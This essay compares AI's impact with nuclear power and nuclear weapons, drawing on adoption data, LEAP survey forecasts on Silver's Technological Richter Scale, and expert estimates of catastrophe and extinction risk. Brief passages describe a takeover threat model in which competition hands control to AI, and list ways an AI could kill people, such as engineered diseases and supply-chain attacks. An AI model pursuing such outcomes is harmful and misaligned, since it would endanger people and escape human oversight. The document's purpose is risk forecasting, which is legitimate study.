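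A more recent estimate, based on Korinek and colleagues' assumptions for the middle of 2026, is that people were using AI for about 1.4% of all work (10% of the 14% of tasks it could affect). Nuclear power supplied under 1% of the world's electricity in 1960, after six years. The gap in value is wider, because labour accounts for about 60% of national income and electricity for under 2%. At those shares, 1.4% of work is worth about 0.8% of national income, while even a full 1% of electricity would be worth only 0.02%, a fortieth as much. However, a reactor produces all of its electricity, while AI only speeds up work that people were already doing. The gain from that speedup is about 0.3% of output, which is still more than ten times the value of nuclear power's share, and AI reached it in less time.

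Investment has also grown faster. Spending by the five technology companies that Wachter and Wachter studied is on course to grow by nearly 50% a year between 2022 and 2026, to about $755 billion, though not all of that is for AI. Even after adjusting for inflation, the 2026 figure is several times what France spent on its 58 reactors, which Koomey and colleagues put at €106 billion including interest. Heavy spending shows only that companies expect to earn a lot. Planners at EDF, the French state utility, also had high expectations, but by the early 1980s its debts were nearly twice its annual sales.

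None of this is visible yet in figures for the whole economy. In a May 2026 post, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. We would expect this if AI's effect is small, but also if it is about 0.3% spread over more than three years, because growth varies by more than that for other reasons.

How widely a technology is used can be a poor measure of its effect. France adopted nuclear power faster than any other large country, partly to reduce its need for oil. But in 2007, according to Grubler, the French used slightly more oil per head than Italians, who had no reactors. Reactors had replaced oil in French power stations, but drivers still needed petrol.

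### Is AI a "normal" technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap between use and effect to close slowly. They divide a technology's progress into methods, applications and adoption. In AI, methods are advances in the underlying models, applications are the products that companies build with those models, and adoption is people and organisations changing their habits to use the products. Methods can improve quickly while applications and adoption lag for years.

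Applications lag partly because a good model is only part of a product. Researchers often cite the "bitter lesson", a rule that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for models but say it has never been close to true for products. The systems that choose posts on social media use very capable models but also contain up to a million lines of hand-written code. Adoption is slower still, because firms have to reorganise work, satisfy regulators, and learn where the product makes mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to electricity, which took decades to transform factories.

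For nuclear power, the slow and expensive part was construction. Once a plant existed, adoption took almost no effort, because households could use its electricity without new habits or equipment. A company can release an AI product to the whole world in a day, but it cannot make an insurance firm redesign its claims department. The spread of electricity is therefore a better guide than nuclear power to how long AI's effects will take. AI could outpace nuclear power in its first years and still need decades to show its full effect.

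*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that social media, search engines and smartphones, which caught on in years rather than decades, are closer parallels to AI than personal computers are. It adds that a survey of adults leaves out the AI that companies build into their own systems and probably misses the heaviest users. These are fair criticisms of the 2024 figures. But smartphones gave people something new to do in their own time, and it is harder to persuade an organisation to change how it works.

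A more important difference is that AI, unlike every earlier technology, may help with its own adoption. According to the reply, AI wrote about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If that becomes usual, the hand-written part of a product will take much less time to build. In May 2026, Google also announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. Narayanan, Kapoor and three co-authors found that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines. Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, and its account did not establish whether the agents had copied from existing systems. Even so, they accept that evidence is mounting that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

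This evidence is about applications. Faster programming will not by itself make hospitals trust a diagnostic tool or regulators approve it sooner. AI could help with some of this too, by training staff or preparing paperwork, but nobody has shown that it shortens the process by much. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

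It objects more strongly to the inference that a technology is normal because it spreads slowly. The speed at which a technology spreads is weak evidence of its importance in either direction. A technology can take fifty years to spread and still change the world more than anything before it, as farming did over a much longer period. Nuclear power grew by 24% a year for a decade and then levelled off at about a sixth of the world's electricity.

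### Could AI stall in the same way?

Utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors because each one cost more than the last and they no longer needed so much new capacity. Regulation contributed by slowing construction. In a few countries voters or governments ended the nuclear programme outright, but most countries never banned nuclear power.

Rising unit costs seem the least likely of these causes to stop AI. Koomey and colleagues contrast reactors, which builders assemble piece by piece on site, with solar panels, which factories turn out by the million at ever lower prices. AI chips also come from factories, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply since 2022. But training the most advanced models has become more expensive, and data centres are large construction projects that need power lines and planning permission.

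That gives opponents something to block. A local limit on data centres would slow the growth of computing power, much as a refused permit kept a reactor off the grid. It would do less to limit the use of AI, because residents could still use models that run elsewhere. A pause in training would also slow the spread of AI less than it might seem. It would delay the next model, but customers could keep using those already on sale, and rival companies could keep training unless they paused too.

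Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could restrict AI directly, as they restrict nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have needed a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they have held up partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are both hard to make. The main techniques of AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that rival countries can match the leading models within months. Advanced chips are also a physical bottleneck, which is why the United States restricts their export, but they are a weaker one because a trained model can be copied to any suitable computer.

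Rules on how people use AI would probably have more effect than attempts to stop its development. A government can ban automated systems from approving loans or prescribing drugs, and firms that want to stay in business will mostly obey. These rules would limit AI's economic benefits more than its dangers because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a criminal can misuse a model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

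AI would come closest to repeating nuclear power's fate if investors lost confidence in it. If AI earned much less than companies expect, they could cancel data centres as quickly as American utilities cancelled reactors. But the nuclear industry kept increasing its electricity output after new orders had largely stopped, because operators learned to run their existing plants better. The average plant was generating 71% of the time in 1990 and 84% in 2003, a gain equal to more than 34 large new reactors, according to the IAEA. Firms are still learning to use the AI they already have, so its effect on output could also keep growing for years after construction stopped.

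## How do forecasters rate AI on a scale that includes nuclear weapons?

The election forecaster Nate Silver set out his Technological Richter Scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. The scale runs from idle thoughts to events that change the planet, with nuclear weapons near the top. In 2025 and again in 2026, AI experts and superforecasters gave odds for where AI will stand on it by 2040. Silver intends each level to represent about ten times the impact of the one below, so their answers come close to a direct forecast of whether AI will matter ten times as much as nuclear technology.

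### The Technological Richter Scale

Silver borrowed two features from the earthquake scale that the physicist Charles Richter created in 1935. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and events at each level are about ten times as rare. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the full passage in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and an invention reaches level 4 once somebody pays for it. Level 5 is for products that are important in their category, such as the leading brand of windscreen wipers.

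| Level | Kind of invention | Silver's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of its decade | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
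| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Silver calls nuclear weapons "something of an odd case". The other inventions at level 9 changed how people live, but people may hardly notice nuclear weapons, even in a country that has them. He puts them at 9 because, he argues, they were in expected-value terms the first invention "that had the potential to destroy humanity".

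An expected value is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Silver gives no figures, but his scale implies some, because each level has ten times the impact of the one below. If the destruction of humanity is a level 10 event, a 10% chance of it counts as much as a certain level 9 event, and a 1% chance counts as much as a certain level 8. Anyone who thinks nuclear weapons are very unlikely to destroy humanity therefore has a reason to rank them below 9, unless they think the weapons do a lot to keep the peace or consider extinction far worse than a level 10 event.

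The passage gives no rating for nuclear power, but we can roughly estimate one. Electricity is an 8, and reactors supply roughly a tenth of it, which suggests a 7. If we allow for the other power plants that would have been built instead of reactors, one could argue for a 6.

A reader who counts only what nuclear weapons have done so far could also reasonably put them at 8, one level below Silver's rating. Silver judges them by their potential, although he judges electricity and the printing press by their record.

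### The panel and its question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first three rounds. The 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answered. Experts receive about $167 for each survey of five or six questions. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the typical superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

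People who agree to fill in such surveys may differ from those who don't. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results changed little. Even after weighting, the economists' average would be too high if those who expect most from AI were also the keenest to answer.

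The panel estimated the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" would reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. The descriptions of the levels followed Silver's closely, but they put the Industrial Revolution at 9 and did not include nuclear weapons, so the panel was comparing AI with agriculture and the wheel. In the reasons that Murphy and colleagues quote for these answers, no one mentions nuclear weapons. Some respondents might have answered differently if they had seen them on the list.

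LEAP normally checks forecasts against what happens and rewards accuracy. It will never do so for this question, which its organisers call "inherently subjective". Instead, they offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations. Experts lose nothing by giving a careless probability, and rewarding interesting reasoning may slightly favour bold answers.

For another LEAP question, forecasters estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios for AI progress. The organisers at first reported these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, but corrected this after readers pointed out the error (see the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*). The question about Silver's scale does not have this problem because forecasters give probabilities directly.

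### What the experts and superforecasters expect

In the summer of 2025, experts gave AI on average a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8 by 2040 and a 32% chance of reaching at least level 9. They gave it a 16% chance of being at level 6 or below, which would make it no more important than the video recorder. The public gave it a 43% chance of reaching at least level 8 and a 22% chance of reaching at least level 9, and the superforecasters' figures were between the two groups'.

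LEAP repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these average probabilities, with the first row found by subtraction:

| AI's level by the end of 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or below | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

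The public still expected less. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, but they differ a good deal on some narrower questions, such as how quickly self-driving taxis will spread.

Some of the change between the surveys could come from different people answering, so it is more informative to follow those who answered both, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026.

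Each level on the scale means ten times the impact, so a rise of 0.39 multiplies the impact by about 2.5, and a rise of 0.20 multiplies it by about 1.6. But individual answers were unstable, even though the question's deadline is fifteen years away. Within nine months, 15% of respondents had raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% had lowered it by more than one point, so about a quarter had changed their estimate of the impact by more than a factor of ten.

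Forecasters who gave high ratings mostly argued that intelligence is unlike anything earlier inventions supplied, and that AI will help to improve AI. Many thought AI had already passed level 6, and some thought it had reached 7 or even 8. Those who gave low ratings expected energy, chips and other scarce inputs to hold it back. One of them noted that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics, and the internet took 15 years to produce the web and another 10 or 15 to change people's lives. On that timetable, even an invention that ends up at level 9 might still be at 8 in 2040.

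Many experts on the panel seem to think AI could reach level 9, matching the Industrial Revolution, without meeting a strict definition of AGI. In the same 2026 survey, the typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. Multiplying the two chances gives about 20%, well below the 35% chance of level 9 or above by 2040. The comparison is rough because it sets typical answers against averages.

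### The chance that AI outranks nuclear technology

The chance that AI will be at least one level above "nuclear" depends on where nuclear belongs on the scale. If nuclear is a 7, AI has to reach 8, 9 or 10, and the experts give that a 70% chance (35% + 24% + 11%). If nuclear is an 8, the chance is 35% (24% + 11%). If it is a 9, AI has to reach 10, and the chance is 11%.

| Level given to "nuclear" | What it best describes | Experts | Superforecasters |
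| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Nuclear power | 70% | 65.5% |
| 8 | Nuclear weapons, judged by their record | 35% | 31.5% |
| 9 | Nuclear weapons, judged by their potential | 11% | 8.5% |

The answer depends far more on where nuclear technology is placed on the scale than on whether the forecasts come from experts or superforecasters. People cite this survey as evidence that AI will matter more than nuclear technology, and it does support that claim for nuclear power. But if nuclear weapons are placed where Silver puts them, the experts' figures imply a 65% chance that AI will still rank below them in 2040 and a 24% chance that the two will rank equally.

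These figures also somewhat overstate the chance of a tenfold difference. Silver uses decimals, so nuclear power might be a 7.8 and AI an 8.1, in which case AI would be one level higher but have only about twice the impact. Suppose each technology is equally likely to be anywhere within its level. AI then has a 50% chance of being at least ten times as important if it is one level above nuclear power, and is certain to be if it is two or more levels above. With nuclear power at 7, the chance of a tenfold difference is half of 35%, plus 24% and 11%, or about 53%. The same method gives 23% if nuclear power is an 8 and about 6% if it is a 9.

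Since level 9 includes the Industrial Revolution, the chance of level 9 or above is roughly the chance of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. The experts' 35% can therefore go into the formula that separates the conditional claim from the unconditional one:

P(AI exceeds nuclear power) = 0.35 × 100% + 0.65 × 54% = 70%

P(AI exceeds nuclear weapons at level 9) = 0.35 × 31% + 0.65 × 0% = 11%

The 54% is the chance that AI reaches level 8 if it does not reach level 9 (35 ÷ 65), and the 31% is the chance that it reaches level 10 if it reaches at least level 9 (11 ÷ 35). Transformative AI is certain to outrank nuclear power on this scale. But it has less than a one in three chance of outranking nuclear weapons by 2040, because they share level 9 with the Industrial Revolution and AI would have to reach level 10.

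### Could AI stop at level 9?

That last result depends on the experts' view that level 9 is more than twice as likely as level 10. Mowshowitz finds such a view hard to make sense of. If AI did get stuck at 9, he asks "how we got a 9 and then did not get a 10 soon thereafter". When he wrote, the best models were about as capable as GPT-4, and he thought they already guaranteed AI a level 8 once people had made full use of them. He expected any large advance beyond the next generation to take AI into the 9s, but thought AI that capable could probably help build something more intelligent than people, which would be a 10.

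Mowshowitz doesn't expect people to remain in charge of such systems, because companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI would outcompete those that hold back. Control would then pass to the machines even if every system did what its owner wanted. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it only describes where competition eventually leads. Laws could slow the process a great deal, and a country might let AI do most of its work long before it let AI run its army or courts. During that time, AI could be a 9 on the scale.

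The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because the survey panel was forecasting AI's level at the end of 2040. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz that level 10 follows soon after level 9, but expects level 9 to arrive in 2038, could still give level 9 a high probability for that date.

A longer deadline makes a rating of 10 easier to defend. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues there is a strong case for "Richter 10.0 AI" within 50 years, and that such AI would rank above agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb. Its author thinks people overestimate what AI will do in the next few years, but expects it to cross a threshold eventually, when it becomes more adaptable than people. When earlier machines took over a job, workers moved to another that no machine could do, but at some point AI could learn the new job before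 they did.

The usual reply is that regulation and other bottlenecks would hold AI back, and the author agrees that they will for a while. To show how AI might eventually get around them, the author imagines 10,000 robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 to build more robots, with no planning rules to follow and no workers to displace. If their number doubles every year for ten years and then every six months for another ten, there are about ten trillion by 2075. The scenario assumes robots that can make all their own parts, including chips, from rock, and nobody has built anything close to that. It shows that the obstacles on Earth need not be permanent, which is a good reason to expect the chance of a 10 to be higher for 2075 than for 2040, but it gives little indication of how much higher.

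If Mowshowitz is right that level 9 can't last, and all of the experts' 24% for it belongs at level 10, the chance that AI outranks nuclear weapons rises from 11% to 35%. The chance that it outranks nuclear power stays at 70%.

### Why the average level misleads

The experts' average rating for AI is about level 8, which is roughly as important as electricity and about a tenth as important as nuclear weapons. This average can understate the impact they expect, because each level means ten times the impact of the one below. For example, equal chances of level 6 and level 10 average to level 8, but their expected impact is about fifty times that of a certain level 8.

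To find the expected impact, we have to convert the levels back into impacts before averaging. If level 7 counts as 1 unit, level 8 counts as 10, level 9 as 100 and level 10 as 1,000. Treating everything below level 8 as a 7 barely changes the result.

| Level | Impact in units | Experts' probability | Probability × impact | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or below | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.2% |
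| 8 | 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 100 | 24% | 24 | 17% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11% | 110 | 80% |
| Total | | 100% | 137.8 | 100% |

An impact of 137.8 units corresponds to level 9.1. AI's expected impact is then about 138 times that of nuclear power at level 7. It is about 14 times that of nuclear weapons if they are at level 8, and 1.4 times if they are at level 9.

The figure of 1.4 is a fairer comparison with Silver's 9 than the 11% chance. He ranked nuclear weapons by expected value, counting a catastrophe that may never happen, so we should rank AI the same way. On that basis, AI and nuclear weapons rate about equally. Using the 11% chance would compare what AI will have done by 2040 with what nuclear weapons might do at any time.

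But the expected impact depends heavily on the 11% at level 10, which contributes four-fifths of it. If the experts had given level 10 only 5%, and the other six points had gone to level 9, AI would come out at 8.9, just below the bomb. The superforecasters' 8.5% gives about 9.05. The 11% average may also hide sharp disagreement, since it would be the same whether every expert said 11% or nine-tenths of them said 2% and the rest said 92%. People dividing 100% among a list of options also tend to give some to each, which would inflate a small probability at the end of the list. And there is little history to check the 11% against, because the only earlier event that LEAP put at level 10 was the rise of humans.

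The middle of the distribution, level 8, indicates how important AI will probably be. People deciding how much effort to spend on preparing for AI should also give a good deal of weight to the expected impact, because the unlikely outcomes matter most. By both measures, AI is at least ten times as important as nuclear power (level 7) but less than ten times as important as nuclear weapons (level 9).

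### How well does the scale measure impact?

This arithmetic assumes that each level is ten times the one below, which nobody has measured. LEAP described the scale to its panel as only "roughly" logarithmic. Even for earthquakes, a step up in magnitude means about ten times as much ground movement but 32 times as much energy. For inventions, the ratio could vary widely from one level to the next. Social media is a high 7 and electricity an 8, although social media could not exist without electricity.

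Silver's second feature, rarity, makes this worse. A technology of the decade comes along a tenth as often as a technology of the year, but it doesn't necessarily have ten times the impact. A respondent who thinks of level 9 as "something that happens once in a thousand years" may have a much smaller impact in mind than one who multiplies impact by ten at each level.

The size of the step has a large effect on the comparison of expected impacts:

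| Each level multiplies impact by | AI compared with nuclear power at 7 | AI compared with nuclear weapons at 9 | Share of AI's total from level 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6.5 times | 0.7 times | 46% |
| 10 | 138 times | 1.4 times | 80% |
| 32 | about 3,900 times | 3.8 times | 93% |

AI is more important than nuclear power in every row, and at least ten times as important unless the steps between levels are quite small. It is more important than nuclear weapons only if each level is worth more than about six times the one below.

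Placing inventions on the scale is also a matter of taste. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, at level 7 and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thought this was plainly wrong, and he moved the blockchain down to "at best a low 6" after polling his readers, who preferred various level 6 inventions by a wide margin. He also thought that credit cards could plausibly be an 8. An informal poll of one writer's readers is weak evidence of an invention's importance, but the disagreement shows that informed people can differ by a full level about technologies they already use. They could easily differ by as much about nuclear weapons, and one level is the entire "ten times" difference in dispute.

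Another difficulty is that the word "net" in LEAP's question is ambiguous. In the 2026 survey, 73% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems over the next twenty years, while 68% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. An expert who expects both might subtract the harm from the benefit and report a modest net impact, or might count both as signs of a large one.

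A high level on the scale can describe a good or a bad outcome. When LEAP asked separately about AI's overall effect on the United States, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Silver gives even odds that a level 10 would turn out well, and Mowshowitz thinks the odds are worse. Both expect it to be either extremely good or extremely bad, so a forecast of level 10 could describe an age of abundance or the end of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a separate survey in which LEAP asked its panel about disasters.

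## Do forecasters expect a greater catastrophe from AI or from nuclear weapons?

The answer depends on how bad the catastrophe is. In 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause human extinction. Specialists in each danger gave figures that made AI the more likely cause of either outcome. Survey answers from 2026 suggest that AI is now also more likely than nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity if it advances quickly, but that nuclear weapons may still be the more likely cause if it doesn't.

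### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October that year with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over four stages, participants gave their own odds, argued about them in teams and revised them. The organisers offered money for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. "Extinction" included any event that left fewer than 5,000 survivors.

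Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecasters, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring". Each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more for coming closer. There is little evidence yet on whether people who are good at this are also good at forecasting the distant future.

The AI figures in the table are from an account the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, and the nuclear ones are from its companion post. All are medians, and the last column gives the ratio between the two.

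| Outcome by 2100 | Who answered | AI | Nuclear weapons | AI ÷ nuclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | Specialists in each danger | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Extinction | Specialists in each danger | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |

Only the superforecasters' ratios compare answers from the same people. The specialists' ratios compare about 30 AI experts' views on AI with 13 nuclear experts' views on nuclear weapons. People who worry about a danger may be more likely to study it, which would raise both groups' estimates by unknown amounts.

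The superforecasters' ranking reverses because they thought a nuclear catastrophe much less likely to kill everyone than an AI catastrophe. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe implies that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The teams' written arguments explain most of this difference. A war between great powers would mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic, where nobody would aim a missile. The main threat to them is nuclear winter, a long period of cold caused by soot from burning cities. Some forecasters expected even a war between India and Pakistan to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

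Remote populations would also be hard for an AI to wipe out, and several teams thought it would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to find and kill them. But an AI system trying to kill everyone could keep trying after its first attempt, whereas a nuclear war ends when the missiles run out. Forecasters also listed many ways an AI could kill people, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains.

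The ranking also changes with the date. For 2030, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe (0.5% against 0.01%), and nuclear extinction ten times as likely as extinction from AI. By 2050, they thought extinction from AI was three times as likely as nuclear extinction. The higher nuclear forecasts for 2030 make sense, since the warheads already exist and an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity did not exist in 2022.

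Hadshar describes the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI as roughly an order of magnitude higher than their estimate for nuclear weapons. A factor of three or five is well below that, so these forecasts do not support the claim that AI is ten times as dangerous.

### Combining catastrophe and extinction

One way to combine the two questions is to estimate expected deaths. Suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the least that qualifies. The superforecasters' medians then give:

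expected loss from AI = (2.13% − 0.38%) × 0.1 + 0.38% = 0.56% of humanity

expected loss from nuclear weapons = (4% − 0.074%) × 0.1 + 0.074% = 0.47% of humanity

The two dangers come out nearly equal. If such catastrophes typically killed 30% of humanity instead, nuclear weapons would be ahead, at 1.25% to 0.9%. Using the specialists' figures, AI is ahead by a factor of three on the first assumption and two on the second. These calculations include only people alive at the time, and someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will give AI much more weight.

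The gap widens if we assume that advanced AI arrives. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters gave odds assuming that AGI exists by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. Their median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, which is more than 13 times their figure for nuclear weapons. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The tenfold claim therefore holds for extinction if we assume AGI, though AGI might also change the nuclear risk.

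Superforecasters also considered AI neglected. When they divided an extra $10,000 among the dangers, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. They also divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on them, and by the end of the tournament they gave the most to nuclear weapons. They seem to have thought that nuclear weapons deserved more money in total but that AI had received too little.

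### How much can such small numbers tell us?

Nuclear history helped the forecasters less than one might expect. Most counted no past catastrophes, since the bombs of 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and one team found that the choice between these counts could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some used the "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has an annual chance below 3/*n*. For 77 years, that gives a ceiling of about 4% a year, which is far too high to help them choose between a total risk of 4% and one of 8% for the rest of the century.

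The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave chances of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee wrote that the size of this effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among people used to working with probabilities, which seems right, but nobody had tested that. If the wording shifts the AI and nuclear answers by the same factor, the ratio between them is more trustworthy than either number.

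### LEAP's ninth survey

LEAP, the institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters, answered questions about disasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The threshold for a catastrophe was again the death of 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

| AI-related catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
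| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Even assuming rapid progress, the experts gave 10%, slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular rate of progress. The difference does not show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP's panel is much larger and includes many economists.

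LEAP's panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any cause, without a separate estimate for nuclear weapons. The experts' median was 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

Under rapid progress, everything other than AI makes up only a third of the risk, so AI must be at least twice as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Under slow progress, AI makes up 30% of the risk, and the answer depends on how much of the other 70% is nuclear. The superforecasters of 2022 put the risk from all causes at about 9%. Causes other than AI made up about 7 points of that, and nuclear weapons made up 4 of those 7. If the same proportion holds for LEAP's experts, nuclear weapons make up about 40% of the total risk under slow progress, which is more than AI's share. Under rapid progress they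 make up about 19%, and AI is about three and a half times as dangerous. This estimate is rough because it combines forecasts from two groups of people, made four years apart. The economists in the earlier growth survey thought slow progress much more likely than rapid progress.

LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters might first frighten governments into acting. They thought smaller disasters quite likely, with the median expert giving a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters therefore mostly doubt that AI will cause the most extreme outcomes.

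The odds of a catastrophe depend heavily on how it is defined. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new. The survey counted any of the following as catastrophic: a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP required a death toll about 800 times higher, and its experts gave that a 1% chance by 2030 even under rapid AI progress. Comparing MIT's figures with a forecast of nuclear war would therefore make AI look far more dangerous than the experts said it was.

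### Nuclear war on its own

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest survey about nuclear war alone. It was a joint project of the institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median was 5% among 110 nuclear experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among the American public.

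The experts thought the danger was spread fairly evenly among five conflicts, though the one between Russia and NATO accounted for slightly more than the others. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. They gave open fighting between Russia and NATO only a 5% chance but thought it would triple the risk. They also thought six policies, including a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear states, would together halve the risk. Most participants were from the United States or Western Europe. About as many experts came from South Asia as from the United States, but very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

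The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the tournament. Two years earlier, superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance by 2050 to a nuclear catastrophe that killed at least 800 million people. That is about 0.06% per year, compared with 0.05% in the later survey for a disaster that killed at least ten million. Any event that kills 800 million people also kills ten million, so the smaller disaster must be at least as likely and should be considerably more likely. Different people may have answered, and the world changed between 2022 and 2024, so the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. But the discrepancy suggests that estimates of this kind could easily be several times too high or too low.

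### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, by far the largest ratio in this literature.

The tournament's superforecasters had an AI-to-nuclear ratio of about five for extinction, which differs from Ord's, although Hadshar writes that they agreed with him on the ratios between risks. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Ord counted anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include a world where people survive but AI systems permanently hold power. It is harder to imagine a nuclear war with permanent effects that leaves most people alive, so the broader definition probably raises the AI figure more. Ord's numbers are also his own judgement,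 formed without a panel or a scoring rule.

### What did the 36% agree to?

Another widely quoted figure comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It found that 36% of them agreed it was "plausible" that AI's decisions "could" lead this century to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

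The 36% is the share of researchers who agreed with the statement, not the probability of a catastrophe. Because the statement includes the words "plausible" and "could", a researcher who puts the chance at 1% might agree with it, and so might one who puts it at 50%. The statement also concerns only how bad an AI catastrophe might be, so someone can agree with it and still think a nuclear war is much more likely than an AI catastrophe.

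Press reports left out some of this caution. In *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (*Fortune*), Bove (2023) wrote that 36% of researchers were "warning" of such a catastrophe, and credited the survey to a Stanford report that had reprinted it. The 36% includes people who only "weakly" agreed and leaves out those who declined to take a side.

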